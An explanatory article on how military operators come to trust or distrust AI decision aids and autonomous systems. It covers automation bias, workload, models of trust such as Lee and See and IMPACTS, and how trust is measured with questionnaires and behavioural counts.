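# Operator trust in military AI: how workload, machine behaviour and their interaction shape it

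## Human-machine teams, trust and workload in military settings

Operator trust in military AI is the attitude that soldiers, pilots, analysts and commanders hold towards machines that identify objects, rank targets, propose plans or fly alongside them. It matters because it partly determines how much people act on the machine's output, and they can err by following bad advice or rejecting good advice.

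A simple aircraft identification task illustrates most of the problem of operator trust. The operator has seven seconds to decide whether an aircraft on a screen is friendly or enemy, based on the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After the operator answers, an AI system makes a suggestion, which may contradict that answer. The operator can then keep the answer or change it.

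Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave this task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Some trials allowed ten seconds. In some of the harder ones, the picture hid one of the three features entirely, so the cadets could not determine the answer by looking. They read either that the system had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way, and its advice was right or wrong at random. In other trials, the advice came from a human analyst. The cadets had to weigh what they saw against advice from a source whose quality they knew only from a one-line description.

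### Teams, decision aids and wingmen

A human-machine team is one or more people and a machine with some autonomy who depend on each other to do a task. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US scientific advisory committee, defines a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. An infantry soldier may depend heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but these are tools rather than teammates because they do not depend on the soldier.

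Military machines meet that condition to very different degrees. The classifier in the aircraft task is a decision aid, which offers a classification, warning, ranking or plan that a person may accept or reject. An uncrewed wingman is a drone that flies with a crewed fighter and carries out parts of the mission itself. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes the US Air Force's Skyborg programme, which aimed to send such drones ahead of the fighters and accept the loss of some to protect other aircraft. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (2024) describes the person as delegating tasks but keeping control of the mission as a whole.

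Some researchers reserve the word "teammate" for machines like the wingman. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, ask why a pilot who calmly sets an autopilot would recoil from flying a dangerous mission beside an autonomous drone. They answer that the autopilot performs a narrow function the pilot can easily check, whereas the pilot has to believe that the wingman will help when needed. They call the autopilot automation, which works only within the context its designers programmed, and the wingman autonomy, which has some authority to direct its own actions and can respond to situations its designers did not foresee. According to a slide presentation on the National Academies website, which draws on a review of 76 studies, a machine teammate must similarly have its own role in the team and a significant degree of agency, so the aircraft classifier would not qualify.

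Experts still disagree about what counts as human-machine teaming and whether to call machines teammates at all. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that calling a machine a teammate misleads its users about what it can do, and he preferred names such as "supertool" that make clear the human is in control. The National Academies committee replied that armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals, and that calling a machine a teammate does not make it a person's equal in responsibility or authority. The Atlantic Council's *Battlefield Applications for HMT* (2023) asked the US Defense Department to widen its definition of human-machine teaming to include decision-support software with no physical form. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses "human-machine teaming" for partnerships with low to medium machine autonomy and "human-autonomy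 teaming" for partnerships with high autonomy.

The wider usage suits the study of trust, because someone must decide how far to rely on the machine in either case. However, the operator learns about the machine in different ways. In their review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) point out that people can watch a machine that cues targets while ignoring its cues, but can observe a machine that carries out actions only by handing the actions over to it. An operator can therefore learn how a classifier behaves before relying on it, but must take the risk of relying on an autonomous wingman to learn how it behaves. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, likewise separates data analysis, autonomous systems and decision support, and finds that the problem of matching trust to the machine and the consequences of a poor match both differ among them.

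### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator would not need trust if they could verify every output without effort, because they would face no uncertainty, or if they would lose nothing from a mistake, because they would not be vulnerable.

A rival definition, proposed in 1995 by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which makes it an intention and so one step nearer to action. *Trust Us*, a conference paper on appropriate trust in AI, combines the two definitions in an account in which people weigh the attitude against the risk they perceive and form the intention as a result. Lee and See use a longer chain from social psychology, in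 which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. In the aircraft task, an operator might believe that the classifier did well in tests, feel comfortable with it, intend to follow it unless something looks odd, and then press the key. Only the last step is reliance, which means acting on the machine's output or leaving a task to it, whatever the operator feels.

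Reliance can be high while trust is low, because other factors also affect whether operators rely on a system. Suppose an air-defence operator has forty tracks on the screen and a classifier that has mislabelled two friendly aircraft this week. The operator thinks poorly of the classifier, but checking one track by hand takes a minute and new ones keep arriving, so the operator accepts most of the labels. Reliance can also be low while trust is high. A pilot may trust an automatic evasion mode and intend to use it, but when a missile warning sounds, engaging the mode takes several steps and there is only time to turn the aircraft by hand. Lee and See note that operators may lack the time to engage automation that they trust and intend to use.

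Experiments have also found a gap between how much people say they trust a machine and how they use it. In a 2002 study that Lee and See cite, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but then used the automated aids less. In another, described by Lyons and colleagues, participants complied with a drone's route planner twice as often once they could see why it proposed a new route, but the earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. An operator's answers to a trust questionnaire are therefore weak evidence of whether they will accept the machine's recommendations, and vice versa.

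Trustworthiness is how far a machine deserves trust for a given task in given conditions. Calibration is how closely an operator's trust matches that trustworthiness. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the machine can do and distrust when trust falls short. Overtrust results in misuse, which is relying on automation where it does not deserve trust, and distrust results in disuse, which is rejecting automation that can do the task.

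Trust can also be about right on average but fail to track differences in reliability. An operator might trust a classifier that is right 95 percent of the time about as much as one that is right 70 percent of the time, which Lee and See call poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the particular function and moment. An operator may have good reason to trust a classifier with large transports in daylight but hardly any reason to trust it with small drones in haze.

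### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means following wrong machine advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission) when other information was available. Konaev and colleagues describe a flight-simulator study that produced both errors. An automated alert warned 25 pilots of an engine fire while the other engine readings stayed normal, and all 25 shut the engine down. The pilots also missed 55 percent of the faults that the automation did not flag, such as a wrongly loaded altitude clearance. Because the fire was a single scripted event, the result does not show how often operators obey false alarms in general. Konaev and colleagues also caution that much of this research concerns scripted automation rather than machine learning. The West Point task is part of newer work that looks for the same errors when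 the adviser is described as AI.

The two errors correspond to two kinds of reliance. One, compliance, is responding when the machine raises an alert, and too much of it produces errors of commission. The other is carrying on when the machine gives no alert.

Following wrong advice counts as automation bias only if the operator had other information available. When a picture shows too little to judge by, an operator who follows wrong advice about it has had bad luck or a poor machine, but has not neglected anything. Kahn and colleagues therefore looked for automation bias only in the easier trials, where the cadets could check the advice against the picture.

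Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject correct machine advice or prefer a human source that is no better. Kahn and colleagues counted every rejection of correct AI advice as algorithm aversion. This definition is broad, since a cadet may reject the advice because they dislike machines or because they are confident in what they saw. The trials with a human analyst help separate these reasons, because a cadet who rejects correct human advice just as often shows no particular aversion to algorithms. Both failings have occurred in combat, in cases such as the Patriot battery that shot down a US Navy jet in 2003 and the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

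### Workload, time pressure and stress

Cognitive workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that their current tasks take up. Time pressure is having less time than a decision needs. Stress is the mental and physical response to a threat, or to a demand that the person doubts they can meet.

Workload, time pressure and stress usually occur together in battle, but they can occur separately. An analyst who follows a dozen drone feeds through a long night has a heavy workload but perhaps no deadline. A gunner with one target, one simple rule and three seconds to act is under extreme time pressure but has little to think about. A crew waiting in a shelter for a missile that may carry chemicals is under severe stress with almost nothing to do.

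Experiments often vary several sources of difficulty at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. Kahn and colleagues varied both the time limit and how much of the picture was hidden, and they gave respondents the harder trials last. If people rely more on advice in such trials, the cause could be time pressure, missing information, or repeating the same exercise for ten rounds. Such experiments also do not reproduce the fear of being shot at.

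Distinguishing workload from time constraints is useful in practice because they can affect reliance at different points. In Lee and See's account, workload helps to form the intention to rely on the machine, together with perceived risk, the effort of engaging the machine, and self-confidence, which is operators' belief that they can do the task without it. Confident operators with little trust in the machine tend to choose manual control, while those unsure of themselves tend to use the machine. Time constraints later affect whether operators act on their intention. Simplifying the controls might help a pilot who cannot engage an evasion mode in time, but would do little for an operator with forty tracks to monitor. Researchers group these and other influences under the human, the machine and the interaction between them.

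### Systems in use in 2026

Konaev and colleagues wrote in 2021 that intelligent systems were "still largely tools and not true teammates", and that most machine-learning systems were not ready for operations. The second judgment is now out of date. The US armed forces run much of their targeting through the Maven Smart System, government-owned software that the data company Palantir develops. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the system combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. *Cameron Stanley* (ExecutiveGov, 2026), a trade-press profile of the Pentagon's AI chief, describes a single interface in which users identify targets, weigh response options and track outcomes. A Pentagon official put the number of users above 100,000 in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

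Defense officials told the press that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war, or about one target every three minutes. This rate comes from the officials' own count and covers a whole campaign in which many people worked in parallel, so it does not show how long anyone looked at a given target. Staffing also hints at the workload. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with Maven and twenty people, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

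Much of Maven's use is unrelated to targeting. Its Pentagon overseer says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, and Marines file routine situation reports through it. This range of uses could reduce the specificity of trust, because a staff officer who has found the software dependable for reports and supply figures may also trust its target nominations, which rest on quite different evidence. Lee and See cite experiments from the 1990s in which a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce people's trust in similar, separate controllers. People can therefore judge similar systems separately, but whether they do so when the functions share one interface is an open question.

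Together, Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva systems pool data from battlefield sensors, let users query it and offer recommendations, according to Kahn and colleagues. Israel has used the Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. The user has to decide whether a nominated building or person is a lawful target and whether to pass it on for attack. The press initially reported that Israeli officers approved Lavender's suggestions within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect and that the results reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept, but they say so in a footnote that cites a single 2024 account.

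### What sets military use apart

Most of what researchers know about trust in automation comes from cockpits, factories and cars. War differs from these settings in ways that limit how far the findings apply there.

One difference in military settings is that an enemy may study a machine in order to fool it, whereas a pump controller in a factory just wears out. Konaev and colleagues recall an image of a turtle that an algorithm mistook for a gun after changes to the pixels that no human eye could see. An opponent who finds such a weakness has every reason to save it for when it matters most, so a long record of good performance is weaker evidence about the next case than it would be in a factory.

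The events that matter most are also rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one aircraft in a thousand is hostile and that a classifier is right 99 percent of the time with hostile and friendly aircraft alike. Among a thousand aircraft, it will almost certainly flag the hostile one, along with about ten friendly ones, so about ten in every eleven "hostile" labels are wrong. An operator who hears "99 percent accurate" and fires on the label trusts it too much. Doubting most of the alarms is sensible, though a careless observer might mistake it for aversion to automation.

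An operator's mistake can kill people, whether by shooting down a friendly aircraft or by letting a missile through. Partly for this reason, US policy requires that autonomous weapons leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A NATO working group, cited by the National Academies committee, listed what a person needs for meaningful control: freedom of choice, the ability to influence the system, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. Of these, heavy workload and short deadlines first reduce time and understanding.

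Rank makes it harder to infer operators' trust from their behaviour, because a junior soldier who follows a machine under orders is relying on it but may not trust it. Operators seldom choose the system, and a commander may set the confidence level at which it nominates targets. Kahn and colleagues raise the possibility that standing procedures could require operators to carry out its recommendations without further thought. Konaev and colleagues note that the institution's safety rules determine whether a machine goes back into use after a malfunction.

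People calibrate their trust through feedback. Lee and See hold that trust depends largely on observing how the automation behaves. The cadets at West Point had five practice rounds and learned immediately whether each answer was right. But an analyst who approves a strike on a building may never find out who was inside, and an operator who holds fire on an unknown aircraft may never learn what it was. So trust can keep rising through a series of errors that nobody has discovered.

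## Models of trust: the human, the machine and the interaction

A model of trust describes what makes an operator's trust rise or fall. Some models list factors, some describe a sequence of steps, and a few use equations to calculate trust after each success or failure of the machine. These models matter for military AI because each suggests a different remedy when operators trust a system too much or too little.

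### The three sets of factors

Konaev and colleagues sort the influences on trust into human, machine and interaction factors. Human factors include age, personality, culture, training, past experience with similar machines, and stress. Machine factors include reliability, robustness in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, responsiveness, transparency, the ability to explain output, and auditability, which means experts can trace the machine's data and design afterwards. Interaction factors include how the human and machine communicate, what the display shows, and who does each task and has authority over each decision. The three groups affect one another, and organisations and cultures influence all of them.

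The interaction between human and machine can matter even when the operator's skill and the machine's reliability stay the same. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, estimated that an army supply convoy with soldiers in the lead truck and uncrewed trucks behind would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. But each remaining soldier would have to do more of the watching and deciding, which would mean a heavier cognitive workload than in a fully crewed convoy. Konaev and colleagues cite evidence that people make more automation-bias errors under heavy workload, so the soldiers might over-rely on trucks that they would have supervised well with more people to help.

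US defence research has concentrated on the machine. In the budget documents for fiscal year 2020, Konaev and colleagues found the word "trust" in only 18 of 789 research components on autonomy and 11 of 287 on AI. This suggests that few programmes studied the operator's attitude directly. It does not show a lack of interest in trustworthy machines, because other components mentioned related properties such as reliability.

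The same machine can affect people differently. Konaev and colleagues describe a US Army Research Laboratory study that sorted people into four groups by demographics, personality, responses to uncertainty and first impressions of automation. The groups differed in their facial expressions in response to automated driving. Expressions are only an indirect sign of trust, but the result casts doubt on whether one display will produce the right level of trust in every operator.

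### Which set matters most

An older division, in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), has human, robot and environmental factors, with the environment in place of the interaction. Human factors covered abilities, such as expertise, and characteristics, such as self-confidence. Robot factors covered performance and attributes, such as a human-like appearance. Environmental factors covered the team, including its communication, and the task, including its complexity.

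Hancock and colleagues collected 29 studies for a meta-analysis, which averages effects across studies. Ten qualified for the analysis of correlations and 11 for the analysis of experiments. The average correlation with trust was 0.26, so a typical factor accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in trust (0.26 squared). In the experiments, the average effect was 0.71 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Both averages pool all three sets of factors, so they do not show which set mattered most.

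The robot factors had the strongest influence on trust. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, summarise the human and environmental influences as minimal, while Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021), in *IMPACTS*, describe the environment as the second strongest influence and the human factors as having almost no effect.

Later meta-analyses found a larger role for human factors. In 2016, Schaefer and colleagues extended the work to automation in general. According to Hou and colleagues, they again found that the machine's properties were important, but human factors mattered more than they had for robots. McGrath and colleagues report that a 2021 meta-analysis of trust in AI, by Kaplan and colleagues, found that both human and environmental factors significantly predicted trust, with strong influences from the user's competence, expertise, culture and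 gender, the level of risk, and how long the team had worked together. The machine's performance and reliability still played a large part. The machine's behaviour is therefore the most consistent influence across the three analyses, and only the robot studies suggest that the human hardly matters.

Even this ranking may not carry over to combat, because an effect size depends on how widely the researchers varied each factor. If an experiment compares a robot that never fails with one that fails a third of the time, and all the volunteers are students of about the same age, the robot will seem to matter much more than the person. Laboratories also cannot vary danger as widely as war does, and Schaefer and colleagues found few studies of environmental factors. A small average effect for the environment is therefore weak evidence that workload and danger matter little to an air-defence crew.

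### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed research on automation in 2015 and divided trust differently, into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the task's difficulty, workload and risk, and on the person's passing states, such as mood, attention and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system and sees of its performance. Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, add that the model separates trust before the interaction, when the operator has only prior knowledge to go on, from trust during it, which changes as the operator relies on the system.

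The evidence on disposition is mixed. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 percent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States. But in an earlier study of negative attitudes towards robots, the US participants had the most positive views. The survey of 18,000 adults also found more trust among younger people. If this difference is generational, trust will rise as younger people replace older personnel, but if it comes from age itself, commanders will continue to trust AI less than the soldiers under them.

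Konaev and colleagues use the three layers to explain why a US Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet in 2003. The operators were young and junior, which may have affected their disposition to trust the system. The threat of chemical attack put them under stress. Their training had encouraged reliance on the automation and gave them too little practice in telling friendly aircraft from hostile aircraft and missiles. The layers are useful for organising the case, but all three would explain too much trust, so the case cannot show which mattered or whether the crew would have held fire without one of them.

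The table shows where three of these schemes place the same influences.

| Influence | Konaev and colleagues | Hancock and colleagues | Hoff and Bashir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, culture, personality | Human | Human | Dispositional trust |
| Task demands and stress | Human, and interaction where the division of tasks causes them | Environment | Situational trust |
| Machine reliability | Machine | Robot | Learned trust |
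| Communication | Interaction | Environment (team) | Learned trust, if it affects perceived performance |

Hoff and Bashir hold that a machine's appearance and manner of communicating affect trust only as far as they change how well people think it performs. Kaplan and colleagues found that human-like features and human-centred language predict trust in AI. Both can be true if people mistake a fluent machine for a competent one. But if operators judged two classifiers equally accurate and still trusted the more fluent one more, that would contradict Hoff and Bashir's claim.

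### A process model and a military design model

McGrath and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO argue that existing models leave out how working together changes trust. Their CHAI-T framework is based on a cycle from research on human teams. The people, the machine and the setting are inputs that affect trust and the team's processes, which affect outputs such as reliance and performance. These outputs then become inputs to the next round of work, or "performance episode".

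Their example is a system that monitors data for anomalies. In a military version, a surveillance system might alert an analyst to a vehicle it cannot identify. The analyst checks another camera, sees a farm truck and corrects the system, which ends the episode. The analyst starts the next episode with a slightly different opinion of the alerts, and the system may make better use of them.

The framework draws on a list of ten team processes, including planning, coordination, managing conflict and keeping up motivation. Of these, monitoring teammates matters most for calibration, because this is how the analyst notices the machine's errors. An analyst with a dozen video feeds has little time to monitor the machine, so workload could prevent calibration without directly changing the analyst's opinion of it.

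CHAI-T as a whole is hard to refute because McGrath and colleagues expect each kind of team to need its own selection of factors. A review they cite identified more than 470 influences on trust in AI, so a researcher who finds no effect from one can always choose another. Its narrower claims are easier to test. For example, McGrath and colleagues suggest that a machine's explanations may be critical for building trust early on and matter less later. An experiment over several months could contradict this if explanations mattered just as much at the end. They also caution that the processes of human teams may not apply to teams with machines, and that most tests of trust models have neglected the feedback from one episode to the next.

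Hou and colleagues wrote the IMPACTS model for the designers of military systems. Its name comes from seven characteristics that, in their view, a machine must have to gain and keep its human partner's trust:

- **Intention:** it supports the operator's goals and makes this clear.
- **Measurability:** people can observe and measure what it does.
- **Performance:** it works reliably and predictably.
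- **Adaptivity:** it adjusts to changes in the operator, the system and the environment.
- **Communication:** information flows both ways, in a useful form and at the right time.
- **Transparency:** the operator can see its reasoning and what it expects to happen.
- **Security:** it withstands accidents and attacks.

They used the list to design a decision aid for drone crews. In some earlier Canadian trials, crews had lost track of the situation and failed their missions. The aid takes a crew through ten steps, including confirming the target's identity, estimating harm to civilians and releasing the weapon. It shows everyone which steps are complete and helps prevent the crew from attacking before they have permission.

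Seven military experts tried the aid in 2018 during Autonomous Warrior, a multinational exercise in Australia. It was part of a larger system for controlling several uncrewed vehicles, and four of the seven named it among that system's three main strengths. But the exercise combined so many prototypes that the evaluators could not assess trust in each one separately, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that it tested their model only indirectly. They also did not compare the aid with a version that lacked one of the seven characteristics. The exercise shows that experts liked an aid designed to have these characteristics, but it does not show that trust requires all seven.

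Some evidence already goes against the stronger claim. Konaev and colleagues describe an experiment with a reconnaissance robot in which explanations had no significant effect on trust when the robot was capable and reliable. People may therefore trust a machine that explains little if it works well enough.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that operators use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and otherwise work by hand. Suppose two operators trust an aircraft classifier at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. One has a self-confidence of 0.8 and identifies the aircraft by eye, while the other has a self-confidence of 0.5 and accepts the classifier's label. They would score the same on a trust questionnaire. The rule also implies that a course in aircraft recognition could reduce use of the classifier by raising operators' self-confidence,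 even if their trust in the classifier stayed the same.

Whether an operator is right to rely on the machine depends on which of them is better at the task. In a table by Abbass and colleagues, based on experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, trust leads to misuse if the operator is better, and distrust leads to disuse if the machine is better. An operator who judges the machine accurately can still choose wrongly by overestimating their own skill.

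Heavy workload is a difficult case for the rule. The air-defence operator with forty tracks on the screen accepted most of the classifier's labels despite thinking poorly of it. If the operator doubted they could check all forty by hand, their self-confidence may have fallen below their trust, as the rule requires. But they may still have felt sure of doing better than the classifier on any single track, in which case the rule works only if self-confidence means confidence in handling the whole load. An experimenter could ask operators about both kinds of confidence and check which one predicts what they do.

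The rule also leaves out the stakes. Abbass and colleagues describe trust as a game in which the person who trusts gains *G* if the other party succeeds and loses *R* if it fails, while not trusting yields zero. If a machine succeeds with probability *p*, the expected value of trusting it is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*R*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *R*/(*G* + *R*). This threshold is 0.5 when the gain and the loss are equal, and 0.9 when the loss is nine times the gain. An operator who gives a classifier an 80 percent chance of being right could therefore sensibly use it to sort reconnaissance photographs but refuse to fire on its advice.

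### A Bayesian model of change over time

The rule takes the current level of trust as given. To calculate how that level changes, a Bayesian model starts with a belief and revises it after each observation. In Guo and Yang's model, trust equals *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the evidence that the machine succeeds and *b* is the evidence that it fails. Each success adds to *a*, and each failure adds a larger amount to *b*.

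Suppose both start at 2, a success adds 1, and a failure adds 3. These weights are illustrative, and a researcher would have to estimate them from how real operators' trust changes.

| Stage | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After eight successes | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| After one failure | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| After fifteen more successes | 25 | 5 | 0.83 |

It takes fifteen successes to undo one failure, but a failure does less damage after many successes. After eighty, trust would be 0.98, and one failure would reduce it only to 0.94. This steadiness is useful if the failure was bad luck, but dangerous if an enemy has just found a way to fool the machine. The same problem arises when a machine changes through learning. Konaev and colleagues cite Heather Roff and David Danks's argument that a weapon's ability to adapt can undermine its human teammates' trust.

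With these weights, trust also settles below the machine's success rate. If the machine is right nine times in ten, every ten cases add 9 to *a* and 3 to *b*, so trust approaches 9/12, or 0.75. An operator who is right 80 percent of the time, and knows it, would then choose to work by hand although the machine is more accurate. Abbass and colleagues describe a similar finding by Dzindolet and colleagues, whose participants began with a favourable view of an automated aid but trusted it less after using it, even when it did better than they did. Continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own eliminated their disuse of the aid. The participants may have given extra weight to the aid's failures, though they may also have overestimated themselves.

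The model counts only what the operator notices. If two of the first eight apparent successes were really undiscovered errors, the operator's trust would be 0.83, but it would have been 0.50 if the operator had known about them.

Combining the model with Lee and Moray's rule shows how an operator's trust can stay low after a failure. Suppose an operator has a self-confidence of 0.75 and stops using the machine when the failure cuts trust to 0.67. Six more successes would bring trust back above 0.75. The user of a target classifier would see those successes while deciding by hand, but a pilot who has taken back control of a drone wingman would not, so trust would stay at 0.67 however good the wingman is.

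The simple version of the model makes the easily tested prediction that the order of events does not affect final trust. Eight successes followed by a failure give 0.67, and so does a failure followed by eight successes. But Konaev and colleagues report that people quickly lose trust when a machine makes mistakes early on, and McGrath and colleagues cite a study in which early performance affected trust in human co-workers more than later performance did. If the same holds for AI, operators who see the failure first should end up with less trust, and the fixed weights would be wrong. A modeller could give early events more weight, but this adds another number to estimate and makes the model easier to fit to any result.

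The equation does not include workload. High workload could cause operators to miss the machine's failures, which would keep their trust too high, or it could lower their self-confidence without changing their trust. Reliance would rise either way, but the remedies differ. Showing operators the errors they missed should reduce trust in the first case and do little in the second.

### The relational objection

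Some researchers doubt that any list of factors can explain trust. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee argue that in most studies, researchers assume that one person supervises a capable machine, so their main problem is what information to show and when. In complex work, people must often decide without complete information, however good the display is, and too much information can tire them so much that they hand the work to the machine. Chiou and Lee therefore treat the person and machine together as the smallest unit that researchers should study. Abbass and colleagues similarly locate trust in the interaction between two parties.

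The convoy supports this view, because the soldiers' extra workload came from how the job was divided between people and trucks. Defenders of factor lists can fairly reply that the lists already include workload, task allocation and risk, and that Konaev and colleagues give the interaction its own set of factors. This only partly answers the objection, because a list can record that workload affects trust without explaining why a particular arrangement of people and machines creates so much work.

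The relational view has its own weakness, which is that it is abstract and hard to test. Chiou and Lee accept this criticism and offer the concept of responsivity, a machine's ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully in varied situations. They propose to judge it by five criteria:

- whether the machine has the resources for its task and warns people when it does not
- whether it anticipates its partner's needs and notices when the person has missed something
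- whether the division of tasks is clear
- whether it understands its surroundings
- whether it puts shared goals, such as the commander's, ahead of an individual user's.

A fast alert that interrupts an operator at a critical moment would do well on a test of speed and badly on responsivity.

Chiou and Lee's literature search returned 2,981 articles, 315 of which they identified as highly relevant. They report substantial support for all five criteria, though more for some of the detailed points than for others. However, they had not yet turned the criteria into a finished scoring tool or tried it on human participants. Researchers still need to test whether responsivity scores predict trust better than separate measures of reliability, workload and communication. If the scores do not, the relational view may describe teamwork well but will add little to predicting trust.

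### The organisational objection

Another objection is that models of operators and machines neglect the institution around them. In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) identify five points at which trust matters: the decision to use AI for a given purpose, the data, how the system processes them, the system's outputs, and the wider organisation. They consider the organisation the most difficult of these and arguably the most critical.

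In one example, which involves no AI, the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, and its parachute regiments lost confidence in the parachutes. The army then required the machine's supervisor to jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed, which helped restore confidence. The soldiers saw that someone who knew the machine well was willing to risk his life on it, though they learned nothing new about how it worked. The story comes from an interview with a retired French colonel, so it illustrates the idea but does not show how often such measures work.

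Balis and O'Neill also claim that the five kinds of trust multiply, so that if one is zero, overall trust is zero. If four of them are 0.9 and trust in the data is 0.1, multiplying gives about 0.07, whereas averaging gives 0.74. Balis and O'Neill offer no scale or data for choosing between the two rules, but an experiment could help. If operators who were told that the data were unreliable still trusted outputs that had proved correct, the multiplication rule would look wrong.

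The usual models account for institutions to some extent. Lee and See included the organisation and its culture among the influences on trust, and training and reputation affect what an operator believes before first using a system. But some errors lie outside the operator's expertise. An officer who approves a strike, for example, cannot be expected to discover that the training data were out of date. Balis and O'Neill point out that other parts of the organisation must calibrate trust in such cases.

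Institutions also affect operators' workload. Balis and O'Neill report that a British armoured infantry brigade on deployment shortened parts of its planning process tenfold while testing automated intelligence assessment. They expect faster headquarters to drift towards planning around the clock, although people still need rest. They also warn that humans may end up monitoring decisions because they cannot make them fast enough. If an army uses all the time it saves to make more decisions, its operators may have no extra time to check the machine.

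Comparing units that use the same system under different rules would help test the organisational objection. One unit might require a second person to check each target nomination, while another lets a single operator approve it. If operators in the two units had similar workloads and trusted the system equally, but relied on it to different degrees, the rules would explain a difference that trust could not.

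## How trust is measured in military operators

To compare two units or test a model of trust, researchers need to measure trust separately from reliance and workload. Trust is an attitude, so they cannot observe it directly. They ask operators about it, infer it from their behaviour, or estimate it from signals such as heart rate and brain activity. These methods can give different results for the same operator because each is also affected by things other than trust.

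### Questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire began as work for the US Air Force. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) described the research behind it, and a journal published the scale in 2000. The scale has twelve statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The researcher reverses the ratings of the statements that express distrust and adds up all twelve, so the total runs from 12 to 84.

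Jian and colleagues' Trust in Automated Systems Survey is popular, but it may not measure trust accurately. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, point out that Jian and colleagues tested words but built the questionnaire from statements. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, later found evidence that the scale skews answers towards trust. An average of 60 out of 84 may therefore overstate how much a crew trusts its classifier. Comparing trust scores for two classifiers is safer, provided the bias affects both equally.

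Another problem is that the single total treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. In an online experiment for *To Trust or Distrust AI*, 1,485 participants watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and filled in the questionnaire. Two separate factors, trust and distrust, fitted their answers better than one. The US Army Research Laboratory (2024) also reanalysed trust data using two factors. The difference could matter in war, because an operator may feel confident in a classifier's ability and also suspect that the enemy has tampered with it. The single total would give this operator a middling score, similar to that of someone with no strong opinion.

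The questionnaire's length is also a practical problem. At four seconds per statement, it takes 48 seconds, long enough for almost seven decisions in the seven-second aircraft task. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) found that a short form predicted people's intentions to rely on an AI system much as the full scale did. The short form is therefore a reasonable substitute, although people do not always act on such intentions.

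Some researchers ask operators to rate their trust on a single slider, which takes a few seconds. But even this interrupts the task and gives operators a rest they would not get in combat. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, add that surveys cannot always capture responses in the moment, however often researchers give them.

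In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, participants instead reported their trust on a slider whenever they wished, and the researchers assumed that each report marked a change in trust. This avoids fixed interruptions, but an operator who is too busy to use the slider will look like one whose trust is steady. Reports would then be missing mostly from the moments of heaviest workload.

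### Counting agreement and switching

Researchers can get evidence of trust from operators' behaviour without asking them extra questions. When operators give an answer, see the machine's advice and then answer again, as the West Point cadets did, researchers can count how often the advice changes the answer.

Suppose an operator classifies 100 aircraft as friendly or hostile with the help of a decision aid. The operator's first answer disagrees with the aid on 30 of them. The aid is right on 20 of these and wrong on 10. The operator switches to the aid's answer on 9 of the 20 and 3 of the 10. Four common measures can be calculated from these numbers.

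| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the aid | (70 + 9 + 3) / 100 | 82% |
| Switching after disagreement | (9 + 3) / 30 | 40% |
| Wrong advice followed | 3 / 10 | 30% |
| Right advice rejected | 11 / 20 | 55% |

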